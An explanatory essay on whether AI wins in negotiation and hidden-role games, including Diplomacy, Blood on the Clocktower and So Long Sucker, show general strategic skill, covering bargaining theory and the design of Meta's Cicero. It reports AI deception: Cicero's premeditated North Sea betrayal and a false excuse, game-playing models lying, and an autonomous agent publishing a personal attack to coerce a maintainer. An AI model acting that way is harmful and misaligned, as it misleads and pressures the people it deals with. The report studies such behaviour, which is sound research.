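# Do AI systems that outmanoeuvre others in negotiation games have general strategic capability?

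## The argument from negotiation games to general strategic capability

In a negotiation game, a player's result depends on the agreements it reaches with other players. Some are board games of alliance and betrayal, such as Diplomacy, and others are classroom exercises in which two people settle a price or the terms of a job. Researchers now have AI systems play both kinds, against each other and against people. They disagree about whether strong play shows a general ability to reach goals among other agents or only an ability to play these games.

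The players in these studies are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to the text they are given. A model becomes a language model agent when someone sets it up to take actions over many steps, such as sending messages, making offers or moving pieces. Its scaffold is the prompts, memory and tools built around the model. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it bargains for. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), for instance, mentions agents that inspect marketplaces and choose products for consumers. In a parlour game, the agent usually has no principal and plays for its own score.

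*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes a typical scene from the game Blood on the Clocktower. In the game, a secret evil team led by a Demon tries to survive while the players vote each day to execute a suspect. Evil also wins at once if the players execute the Saint, who is on the good side. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil side and copies of the older Claude Opus 4.6 played the good side. The good players had correctly identified the Demon. One evil player could take over as Demon if the first one died, and it noted in its private reasoning that the town "wouldn't have any way to know." In public it joined the calls for execution, on the condition that if the game continued afterwards, the town would conclude that the supposed Saint had been lying and execute that player next. The Saint replied "Fair deal," sure of being proved right.

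Clocktower is a hidden-role game and not strictly a bargaining game, but the trap was an offer. It worked on the Saint because the evil player had predicted what the others would conclude from an event they misunderstood. Patel infers from 386 such games that models have become much better at strategic reasoning and at coordinating with one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would win about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6, released that February.

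Others draw similar conclusions from other games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and says the findings apply far beyond them. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reported the same simulations as a sign of skill at strategic reasoning, but warned that nobody can extrapolate the findings to the real world. These two readings are hard to reconcile, because if the skill is general, at least some of the findings should extrapolate.

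### What there is to win in a negotiation

Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 for a used machine and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. A reservation price normally depends on what a party gets if the talks fail, its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The seller may have a standing offer of 60 from a dealer, and the buyer may know of an equally good machine elsewhere for 100. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both parties better off than no deal, and this range is called the bargaining zone. At a price of 75 the seller gains 15 and the buyer 25, while at 90 the seller gains 30 and the buyer 10. The gains total 40 either way, so haggling over the price only divides that total. Negotiation teachers call this value claiming.

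Neither party knows the other's limit, so each can gain by predicting it and by deceiving the other about their own. If the seller persuades the buyer that a dealer has offered 90, the buyer will stop expecting a lower price, and the seller takes at least 30 of the 40. But a seller who invents an offer of 105 drives the buyer away and gets only the dealer's 60. If the buyer's limit were 50, there would be no bargaining zone, and the right result would be no deal. Not every model reliably walks away in such cases, and Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) made doing so one of the requirements for narrowing 326 candidate models to a final set of 13 in *PieArena*, a benchmark built on business-school cases.

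A second issue can make the total larger. Suppose the prices above assume delivery next month, and delivery this week would cost the seller an extra 10 but be worth an extra 30 to the buyer. With delivery this week, the seller needs at least 70, the buyer will pay up to 130, and the zone is 60 wide.

| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 75, delivery next month | 15 | 25 | 40 |
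| Price 95, delivery this week | 25 | 35 | 60 |

The seller gives way on delivery, the buyer gives way on price, and each ends up 10 better off. This is value creation, and it requires knowing what the other party cares about. Concealment can backfire, because a buyer who hides their hurry to avoid paying for it may never hear that early delivery is possible. An agent that bluffs superbly could therefore still be a mediocre negotiator, because it fails to find the joint gain of 20.

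The scaffold affects how much value an agent finds, so a weaker model's result partly reflects its scaffold. Zhu and colleagues put the same model on both sides of a job negotiation and measured the joint gain on a normalised scale. Pairs of business students averaged 0.87. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.80 on its own and 0.90 with a scaffold that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. GPT-5 scored 0.96 without the scaffold and 0.97 with it.

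### The four premises

The inference from scenes like the one in Clocktower to general strategic capability, meaning the ability to reach goals against or alongside other agents in many unlike settings, including unfamiliar ones, needs four premises:

1. Success in these games requires social reasoning, that is, reasoning about what other players believe, want and will do.
2. The systems succeed by modelling other players and influencing them, and not by some other route.
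3. The skill carries over to real negotiation.
4. The skill is part of one ability that also serves other strategic tasks.

A game in which players talk does not necessarily test social reasoning. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) say in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that Diplomacy demands social intelligence, but they also cite an analysis that attributed the success of Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy system, mainly to tactics. If agents won just as often when they could not send messages, that would be strong evidence against the premise that the game tests social reasoning. Memorised play would also count against it, and Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) point out in *LieCraft* that strategy guides for familiar games are widely available online.

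The length of a game can change what it tests. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports on So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed so that nobody can win without betraying someone. In January 2026, four models played 146 games. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, won 67% of the shortest games without using the tool for private reasoning. Its win rate fell to 20% in the longest games, while that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 9% to 70%. The report attributes this to luck mattering more in short games. If so, only the long version provides much evidence about social reasoning.

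Even if a game rewards social reasoning, a system might win it in some other way, for instance because its opponents are weak. An agent's private notes about its rival aren't enough to show that it won by social reasoning, because the set-up may have required them. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) quotes Claude Sonnet 4 explaining a sudden nuclear escalation as a way to exploit a rival that would "likely expect continued restraint". But Payne's scaffold made every model assess its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move before choosing its own. We would need to know whether the forecasts were accurate and whether they changed the move. If an agent played the same way after someone altered its forecast, that would be evidence against the premise that it wins by social reasoning.

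There is already some evidence of a gap between how well models predict other players and how well they act on those predictions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) concludes that modelling a partner and carrying out a strategy over many turns are distinct abilities in current models, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) attributes the models' difficulties to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions. The So Long Sucker experiment also suggests such a gap. Members of the public each played against three AI agents and won 88% of the 605 completed games, even though 92% of the 23,555 private thoughts the agents recorded mentioned the human player. Moonshot's Kimi K2 wrote 21,040 of these thoughts and won 3.5% of its games, while GPT-OSS wrote two and won 2.1%.

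Those games also give some evidence on whether the skill carries over to dealings with people. Gemini 3 Flash, which had won 70% of the longest games against other models, won 3.7% against humans. I would not read this as a clean measure of transfer, since the agents aimed 86% of their captures at one another, which did much to help the human win. Still, it shows that a model's record against other models can be a very poor guide to how it will do against people. People also bargain differently from agents. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a conquest game with private, non-binding deals. They found that humans accepted a deal without a counteroffer 56% of the time, compared with 68% for agents, and that humans kept their word less reliably.

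Zhu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students in written cases. These cases are closer to real bargaining than a board game is, but they still have fixed scoring rules. The premise would be seriously weakened if agents that do well in such exercises did no better than weaker agents in negotiations involving money, long relationships and unscripted issues.

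If strategic capability is a single underlying ability, the same systems should do well across unlike tasks. That premise would fail if scores in different strategic settings were barely correlated, or if training on one game improved performance only in that game. Duffy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between Diplomacy scores and general chatbot ratings, which could reflect a common ability or just competence with language. Payne's tournament looks less favourable to the premise. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games and a third of its games with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won no open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. A change as small as adding a deadline reversed their ranking, although the win rates are rough because each model played only twelve games against its rivals.

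The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. If some premises are false, the conclusion might still be true on other evidence, and the remaining premises can still be useful. For example, a company that wants an agent to buy office supplies needs the agent's skill in games to carry over to real negotiation, but doesn't need it to be good at military strategy. A government worried about AI systems that could outwit it in every domain also has to consider whether a single ability underlies skill in all of them.

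### Capability and disposition

All four premises concern capability (what a system can do), whereas many of the most alarming stories about AI agents concern disposition (what a system tends to do unprompted). *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction but calls disposition "propensity". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition of capability from philosophy, in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that definition, one performance shows little about capability. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, raised their agents' win rate from 22% to 33% just by changing the instructions on how to negotiate.

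Anthropic (2026) cites an incident in which a volunteer who maintained a piece of open-source software rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a reversal. Writing a hostile post takes no great strategic skill, and the incident is worrying because the agent turned to coercion at all. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* describes a resource-gathering simulation with GPT-5.4 agents in which no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived in 29% of their messages and competing agents in 22%. It is hard to see what agents with aligned goals would gain from deception, so the 29% figure is evidence of a tendency to deceive but very little evidence of strategic skill.

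Some experiments measure willingness to deceive separately from skill at deceiving. In Olson and colleagues' game, each player secretly chooses whether to cooperate or to sabotage the group. The choice measures willingness, and whether the player then escapes accusation measures skill. All twelve models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were willing to deceive, but they differed in skill. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues record an agent's private intention, public announcement and final action separately, so they can tell a planned lie from a change of mind.

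A system's disposition can also distort measurements of its capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skill and a low tendency to manipulate, which will do worse at persuasion tasks than its skill alone would suggest. GPT-5.2's record in the nuclear simulations may be an example. The model was passive and lost when it had no deadline, but escalated abruptly and won when it had one. If restraint explains the losses, they are poor evidence of what the model could do, and the reversed ranking is weaker evidence against a single strategic ability than it first appears.

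Frequent lying also does not show that a model negotiates well. Zhu and colleagues measured a lie rate of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and rates in the single digits or low double digits for xAI's models. Yet Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 both created more joint value than the pairs of business students.

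## Why games with several players are used to test social reasoning

Researchers who want to test social reasoning tend to look beyond chess and two-player poker. Both are zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses, so a player can in principle do well without any idea of what the opponent is thinking. That approach mostly stops working once there are three or more players who can talk. This is the main argument for the first premise, that success in negotiation games requires social reasoning.

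### Playing safely against one opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can judge each strategy by its worst case. They imagine an opponent who knows the strategy and makes the most damaging reply, and they choose the strategy whose worst result is least bad. The minimax theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann in 1928, says that in any finite game of this kind the two players' worst-case calculations agree. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, write it like this, where x and y are the two players' strategies (including random mixtures of moves) and A is the table of payoffs to the first player:

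max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V

In a two-player zero-sum game, the most that the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the second player can hold them to, so neither player needs to adapt to the other.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random a third of the time will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie a third, whatever the opponent does. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, use this example to explain why such a strategy can't lose on average, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on each side. But it doesn't always win the most rounds. Against someone who always plays rock, it only breaks even, while always playing paper wins every round. So reading an opponent can help a player win more in a two-player game like this, but it isn't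 necessary to avoid losing on average.

Programs usually find safe strategies by self-play, in which a program starts with random moves, plays against copies of itself, and shifts towards the moves that would have done better. A crude version can go round in circles, learning to play paper against a copy that plays rock, then scissors against paper, then rock again. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns about such cycles in games with hidden information, such as poker. In two-player zero-sum games, the method behind Pluribus avoids this problem by averaging the program's strategy over the whole of training. In rock-paper-scissors, the average is to play each move a third of the time, which is the safe strategy.

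Large games can't be solved exactly, so in practice the guarantee holds only approximately. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used self-play to train an agent called DORA on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. DORA was superhuman without a model of its opponent, averaging 78% against top human players over 26 games after a correction for luck. But they also trained a second program only to find DORA's weaknesses, and it beat DORA in more than 85% of games.

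### Three players dividing 100

Suppose three players, A, B and C, must divide 100 by majority vote, so any two can agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. A and B agree on 50 each. C then offers A 60 and keeps 40, so A gains 10 by switching. B, who now has nothing, offers C an even split, and C gains 10 by accepting. A is now left with nothing, so A has good reason to make a new offer.

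No division puts an end to this. If the shares a, b and c were stable, no pair could do better by breaking away. Any pair can take the whole 100, so each pair would already need to have at least that much:

a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 100, b + c ≥ 100

Each share appears twice in these three conditions, so adding them gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300. The shares would have to total at least 150, but there is only 100 to divide. Narahari (2012) makes the same argument with a prize of 300 in the lecture notes *The Core*.

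Worst-case reasoning does not help A here, because B and C can always join forces, so the most A can guarantee is zero. To get more, A has to be in the winning pair, and that depends on what B and C expect, whom they trust and what they think A will do next.

Real players do settle on a division, and Narahari points out that they may have made a binding agreement or may fear that reopening the talks will leave them worse off. In Funaki, Sol and Willinger's *Equal division among the few* (2025), people repeatedly played a three-person game with no stable division. Over 86% of the coalitions that formed were pairs, and the most common division was an equal split between the members. These findings don't determine which two players will form a pair.

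Players can have this trouble even when they aren't allowed to talk. Hughes and colleagues describe a game in which three players each pick one of two options. If one player picks differently from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others split the prize. If all three match, they split it three ways. Suppose one player stubbornly picks the same option every time. The other two could both pick the opposite option and get half the prize each, but whoever switches first gets nothing. When the researchers simulated two standard learning agents in this position, both ended up copying the stubborn player and getting a third of the prize. In 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, a stubborn player could create a dilemma of this general kind for the other two.

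Adding players doesn't always make a game social. Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker with a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents, and computing the core of that strategy by self-play would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) offers a possible explanation. It proves that self-play strategies carry over to new opponents if the game is close to a set of separate two-player contests, one for each pair of players, and a further stability condition holds. Six-player poker may be roughly like that because players have little opportunity to help each other, but a game built on alliances is not.

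### Cheap talk and promises

Alliances usually begin with talk, and in most of these games sending a message does not itself affect a player's payoff, and nobody can enforce what it promises. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that a sensible player can still learn from such messages. In their example, a company must give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one without knowing her ability. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. But the company learns nothing from her saying that she is able if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, a vague statement can still be informative, because the next stronger claim may exaggerate more than she wants.

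How much talk can achieve depends on how far the speaker's interests align with the listener's. Wolitzky (2024) notes in the lecture *Cheap Talk* that if the speaker gains exactly what the listener loses, talk can't change what either can expect to get. But even a little common interest can be enough to make talk useful. Suppose a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so praise for both goods is uninformative, but the seller has nothing to gain by recommending the worse one. In Wolitzky's numerical example, an honest statement about which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer benefits as well.

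This is why talk can matter when three players divide 100, even though their gains always add up to the same total. Any two players share an interest in leaving out the third, so B may have good reason to believe something A says about C.

Promises have an extra problem, because the speaker has to want to keep them later. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two partners who each choose how hard to work. If both work hard, each gets 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Whatever the other does, each partner does better by slacking, but each wants the other to work hard, so a promise to work hard is not credible if they will meet only once.

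Repeated play can make the same promise credible. Suppose each partner works hard until the other slacks, and then slacks forever. Breaking the promise gains 1 today (8 instead of 7) and loses 1 in every later round (6 instead of 7). If the chance of another round is always p, the expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if p is at least 1/2. But if the partners know which round is last, the promise is no longer credible. Nobody has a reason to keep it in the last round, so nobody has a reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the start. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this puzzle as the Chainstore Paradox.

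Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. A good player therefore has to judge how far each partner will keep their word.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer published in 1959, centres on alliances and non-binding talk. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and the number a player holds determines how many armies and fleets they can have. A player who controls 18 wins, but the surviving players can agree to a draw instead.

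Before each set of moves, the players negotiate, often in private. They can promise anything, and no agreement is enforceable. Then everyone secretly writes orders for their units, which take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water.

Diplomacy has no dice and every unit is equally strong, so a single army can't dislodge another without help. If France has an army in Burgundy, a German army in Munich can't take the region alone. With support from an Italian army in Marseilles, the attack has a strength of two against one and succeeds, as long as nobody supports the French army or disrupts the Italian one. Germany finds out whether Italy gave the promised support only when everyone's orders are revealed. Most powers start with only three units, so they struggle to get far without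 this kind of help.

Researchers also use a "no-press" version, in which players can't send messages. DORA's results in this version show how much the number of players matters. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it on the seven-player game, again without any human data. Against six copies of SearchBot, an agent from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) that had learned from human games, DORA got 11% of the score, below an equal share of 14.3%. One SearchBot playing against six copies of DORA got only 1.1%. Even two separately trained versions of DORA did badly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%.

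The likely reason is that each group had settled on its own conventions, such as which of two allies attacks and which one supports. An order to support an attack is useless if the ally attacks somewhere else. DORA needed no such conventions in the two-player game, where a very similar method had beaten top humans.

### Did intelligence evolve for social life?

Social games are appealing partly because of an older idea that intelligence evolved for social life. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, begins with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly learned that one part of the Model T never wore out and ordered a cheaper version. Humphrey argued that natural selection, similarly, should not maintain more ability than an animal needs. If apes and monkeys are cleverer than they need to be to find food, they must need their intelligence for something else, and Humphrey proposed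 that it was the difficulty of living with others who are also clever.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later popularised the term "Machiavellian intelligence" for a version of the idea that stressed manipulation and shifting alliances. Robin Dunbar connected the idea to anatomy with his social brain hypothesis, under which primates that live in larger groups should have larger brains, especially a larger neocortex. If this is right, it seems natural to treat skill at alliances as a sign of general intelligence.

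The evidence is mixed. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review, cites an analysis in which brain size was associated with diet and home range size, but not with group size. It also cites a study of 567 animals from 36 species in which self-control was associated with a varied diet, but not with group size. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reaches a similar conclusion about octopuses and their relatives.

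In defence of the hypothesis, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* argues that the two studies that found no link with group size had tested what constrains brain size rather than what selected for it. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, pooled 44 published analyses and found that social life was associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) reached the intermediate conclusion stated in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*.

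Even if Humphrey was right, his hypothesis would only modestly support the argument about AI, because it concerns why brains evolved, and language models became capable by a very different route. It also wouldn't show that social skill and general skill always go together. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species, and those from species with larger groups did better only on the social task.

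### What a win measures

A game can demand social reasoning in theory and still have low construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for choosing hidden-role games: they best separate the models on a leaderboard, and they effectively test the ability to deduce and persuade. The first reason is weak evidence for the second, because a game could also separate models by their memory for long conversations or their care in following rules.

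Many of these games are also designed to reward betrayal, so a model's lies in them are weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. This is less of a problem for measuring capability, since a game that never rewarded deception couldn't be used to test whether a model was good at it. The bigger problem is that games end, so a player who betrays an ally on the last turn of Diplomacy loses nothing afterwards, whereas a supplier who cheats a customer may lose years of orders. One remedy is to use a wider range of games. *SocialGym* (2026) uses 22, covering cooperation, coordination, negotiation and deception.

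Goals in games are also fixed and known. Everyone in Diplomacy knows that everyone else wants supply centres, while a real negotiator often has to find out what the other side wants and can put new issues on the table. *SocialGym* by design requires results that a program can verify, and it's hard to see how a test could have clear scores without fixed goals. Players still have plenty to predict, because an ally's plans for this turn remain hidden. But a game like this is a better test of predicting intentions than of discovering what others want, which negotiators need to do to create value.

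Models may have memorised strategy guides, and stock advice might be enough to beat weak opponents. But human experts read the guides too, and a Diplomacy player can't learn from one whether Italy will support an attack on Burgundy this turn. Researchers can reduce the problem by inventing a new game, as Olson and colleagues did, or by changing the rules of a familiar one so that the usual advice fails.

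The most serious objection to using Diplomacy to test social reasoning is that players may win by tactics rather than negotiation. The AI agent SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular Diplomacy website without sending any messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament of no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages, with 62 humans and two versions of a later agent, Diplodocus. The two versions had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games. So an agent can be excellent at much of Diplomacy without being able to negotiate, and a win in the full game, which allows messages, doesn't by itself show skill at persuasion.

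But these results don't show that social reasoning is unnecessary. The humans in that tournament couldn't talk either, so it reveals little about how a silent agent would do among players who were making deals. Diplodocus also relied on a model of how people play. During planning, it scored each player's options as

reward − λ × (distance from human-like play)

where a program trained to imitate people defined human-like play, and λ set how much the distance counted. Diplodocus assumed that the other players stayed closer to human habits than it did itself. That is reasoning about what others will do, although it concerns people in general and involves no view of what a particular rival believes.

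Given these problems, some researchers now measure more than wins. Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) point out in *MafiaScope* that a correct vote may be a guess. With one traitor among five players, an honest player who votes at random for one of the other four will be right a quarter of the time. Their software therefore asks each agent private questions after every public statement and compares the agent's suspicions with the true roles. It asks these questions in copies of the conversation, so they can't affect the game.

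Reading other players is also a different skill from influencing them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separates the two, and tests influence by whether an agent's messages change how the group later votes. *QUACK* (2026) checks what agents say against a record of what happened in the game. The strongest of the three models it tested got 15.1% of its checkable claims about places and movements wrong. An agent's win rate doesn't show whether it won a vote because of a false claim or in spite of it.

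Comparisons between games need similar care. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the result depends on who can speak and how much of the history each player can see, as well as on the model. If one agent sees a full record of past promises and another sees only the last few messages, the first may seem better at judging whom to trust only because it can check who has lied before.

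## What AI systems have done in the board game Diplomacy

An AI system can win at Diplomacy by making better moves than its rivals, persuading them to help it, or betraying them at the right moment. Cicero, which Meta entered in an online league in 2022, is the most useful case for telling these apart, because Meta published how it worked and other researchers later studied its games.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the full game. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI." Researchers have since disputed how cooperative Cicero was and how much its messages contributed to its wins.

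### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero combined a language model that wrote messages with a planning program that chose moves. Meta's team had records of 125,261 games people had played on the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of these included messages, 12.9 million in total. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

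Cicero began each turn by predicting everyone else's moves. A program that had learned to imitate people estimated how likely each move was, given the board and the conversation so far. For example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. In one version of the exchange, England agreed to leave the English Channel. Cicero estimated an 85% chance that it would, and pulled back its own fleet. In another, England replied that it couldn't trust France. Cicero estimated about a 90% chance of an attack, kept its armies on the coast and attacked Edinburgh.

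Imitation alone would be a poor guide, since people often promise things that they have good reason not to do. The planner therefore adjusted each prediction for the other player's self-interest. It used the same trade-off between reward and human-like play as Diplodocus, Meta's agent for the version without messages, except that what counted as human-like now depended on the conversation. If the other players' moves stay fixed, the predicted chance of a move is proportional to

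(chance that a person would make the move) × exp(value of the move to that player / λ)

where a larger λ keeps the predictions closer to human habits.

Suppose that after a friendly message the imitation program gives England an 80% chance of retreating and a 20% chance of attacking, and that λ is 0.1. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England than retreating, the weight on attacking rises from 0.2 to about 0.54, and the predicted chance of an attack is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.80), or about 40%. If attacking is worth 0.3 more, the chance is about 83%. Cicero could therefore rely less on a promise that the other player would gain by breaking, without a separate program to detect lies. The value of each move also depends on what everyone else does, so the planner repeated the calculation many times and averaged the results.

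Cicero also had to allow for what each player knew. If it was planning with Germany to attack England, its prediction of England's move had to reflect that England hadn't seen their messages. It therefore predicted each player's move from its own conversation with that player.

Cicero then chose its own move by a similar rule. Like Diplodocus, it used a smaller λ for itself than for the others, so the conversation affected its predictions of their moves more than its choice of its own.

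Once it had a plan, Cicero gave the language model the moves it intended to make that turn and the moves it was seeking from the message's recipient. It chose the recipient's moves by picking the ones that were best for Cicero among those the recipient was reasonably likely to make. The language model then wrote a message to match both players' moves. Cicero recalculated the plan every time it sent or received a message.

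To teach the model to match messages to moves, the team had to label millions of old messages with the moves they implied. They trained a program to do this using cases in which the players seemed to be telling the truth. They couldn't use the senders' actual orders as labels, because some senders were lying and others later changed their minds. The language model learned to write what a sincere player with the given plan would write, so its messages about the current turn should have been honest as long as it received Cicero's real plan.

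Several filters then checked each message. A set of 16 classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a small test. Another filter removed 65% of the messages that didn't fit the planned moves. A third estimated how the other players would respond and removed messages that would leave Cicero worse off, such as one that told a neighbour about a coming attack.

Expert players judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan before filtering, compared with 76% for a version of the language model given neither the board nor the plan.

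Cicero played 40 anonymous league games between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The team didn't tell players which games included an AI, and no message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed.

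### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, cite a stronger claim from one of the developers, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They searched the records of its games and found several cases that seem to contradict the developer's claim.

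In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and when the player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical fault once took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

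Park and colleagues call the North Sea case premeditated deception. They argue that a change of plan can't explain it, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it reassured England. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth, which a system can do without having beliefs or goals. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by considering what a system causes others to accept, regardless of what its developers intended.

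Cicero's design shows how such messages could arise. It tied messages to its plan only for the current turn. For later turns it used a program that imitated people, so a promise about next year reflected what a person might do, not what Cicero had decided. It could also send a sincere message, recalculate and then do something else. Its filter against messages that would harm its own position would block a candid warning to England but might let a reassuring one through. Checking a remark about a girlfriend against the plan would achieve nothing, because the remark has nothing to do with moves.

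The word "premeditated" is slightly misleading, because Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and had no model of how a message would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Although it could mislead England in the current turn, it couldn't plan to win England's trust over several game years and then betray it.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often players broke their commitments in 24 new games with Cicero. They used a program to compare what players said they would do with their final orders. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet people marked 14.4% of messages from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people.

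Only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also couldn't detect a false offer of alliance that didn't mention a specific move. Even so, the comparison gives some support to "largely honest", at least by the standards of Diplomacy players, but not to "never".

People reported lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and about 2% of their messages to each other.

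### How much did Cicero's messages help?

Park and colleagues say that deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. That's plausible, but we can't tell from one game how Cicero would have done if it had kept its word. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure more directly how much talking helped Cicero, and concluded that it won mainly through tactics.

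Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 games, compared with about 14 expected by chance, because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. The number of supply centres is more informative. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria and 6.9 as Turkey, while people averaged 1.0 and 1.1. As Italy, the averages were almost equal, at 4.1 for Cicero and 3.9 for people.

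To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before the talking started, and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient made the suggested move and hadn't already planned it.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

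Cicero was therefore about half as persuasive as people were, but this may understate its skill. The players knew that at least one opponent was a computer, and they became fairly good at spotting it, so some may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a computer. Players in the 2022 league had no such warning. Cicero also favoured suggestions that the recipient was already likely to follow, and this measure doesn't count a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient had already planned the move.

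Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero. In each game, four copies were silent and the other three used ordinary language, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. Copies using the best kind of communication gained 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

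This is good evidence that copies of Cicero had little need to talk to each other, but weaker evidence about games with people. Copies of one program share the same habits, so they can predict each other fairly well without messages, whereas a human neighbour who hears nothing from Cicero might reasonably assume it is hostile. Neither Meta's team nor Wongkamjan and colleagues report testing a silent Cicero among people who were making deals. Tactics probably explain most of Cicero's success, but it's uncertain how much its messages to human opponents helped.

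### Better moves without any talk

Agents that can't send messages can still gain a lot through their moves alone. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army-based power, mainly as a naval power in the early game. In another game, playing as Italy, it moved into one of Austria's home centres early on. Players would often take this as an act of war, but Diplodocus still finished in an extremely strong position.

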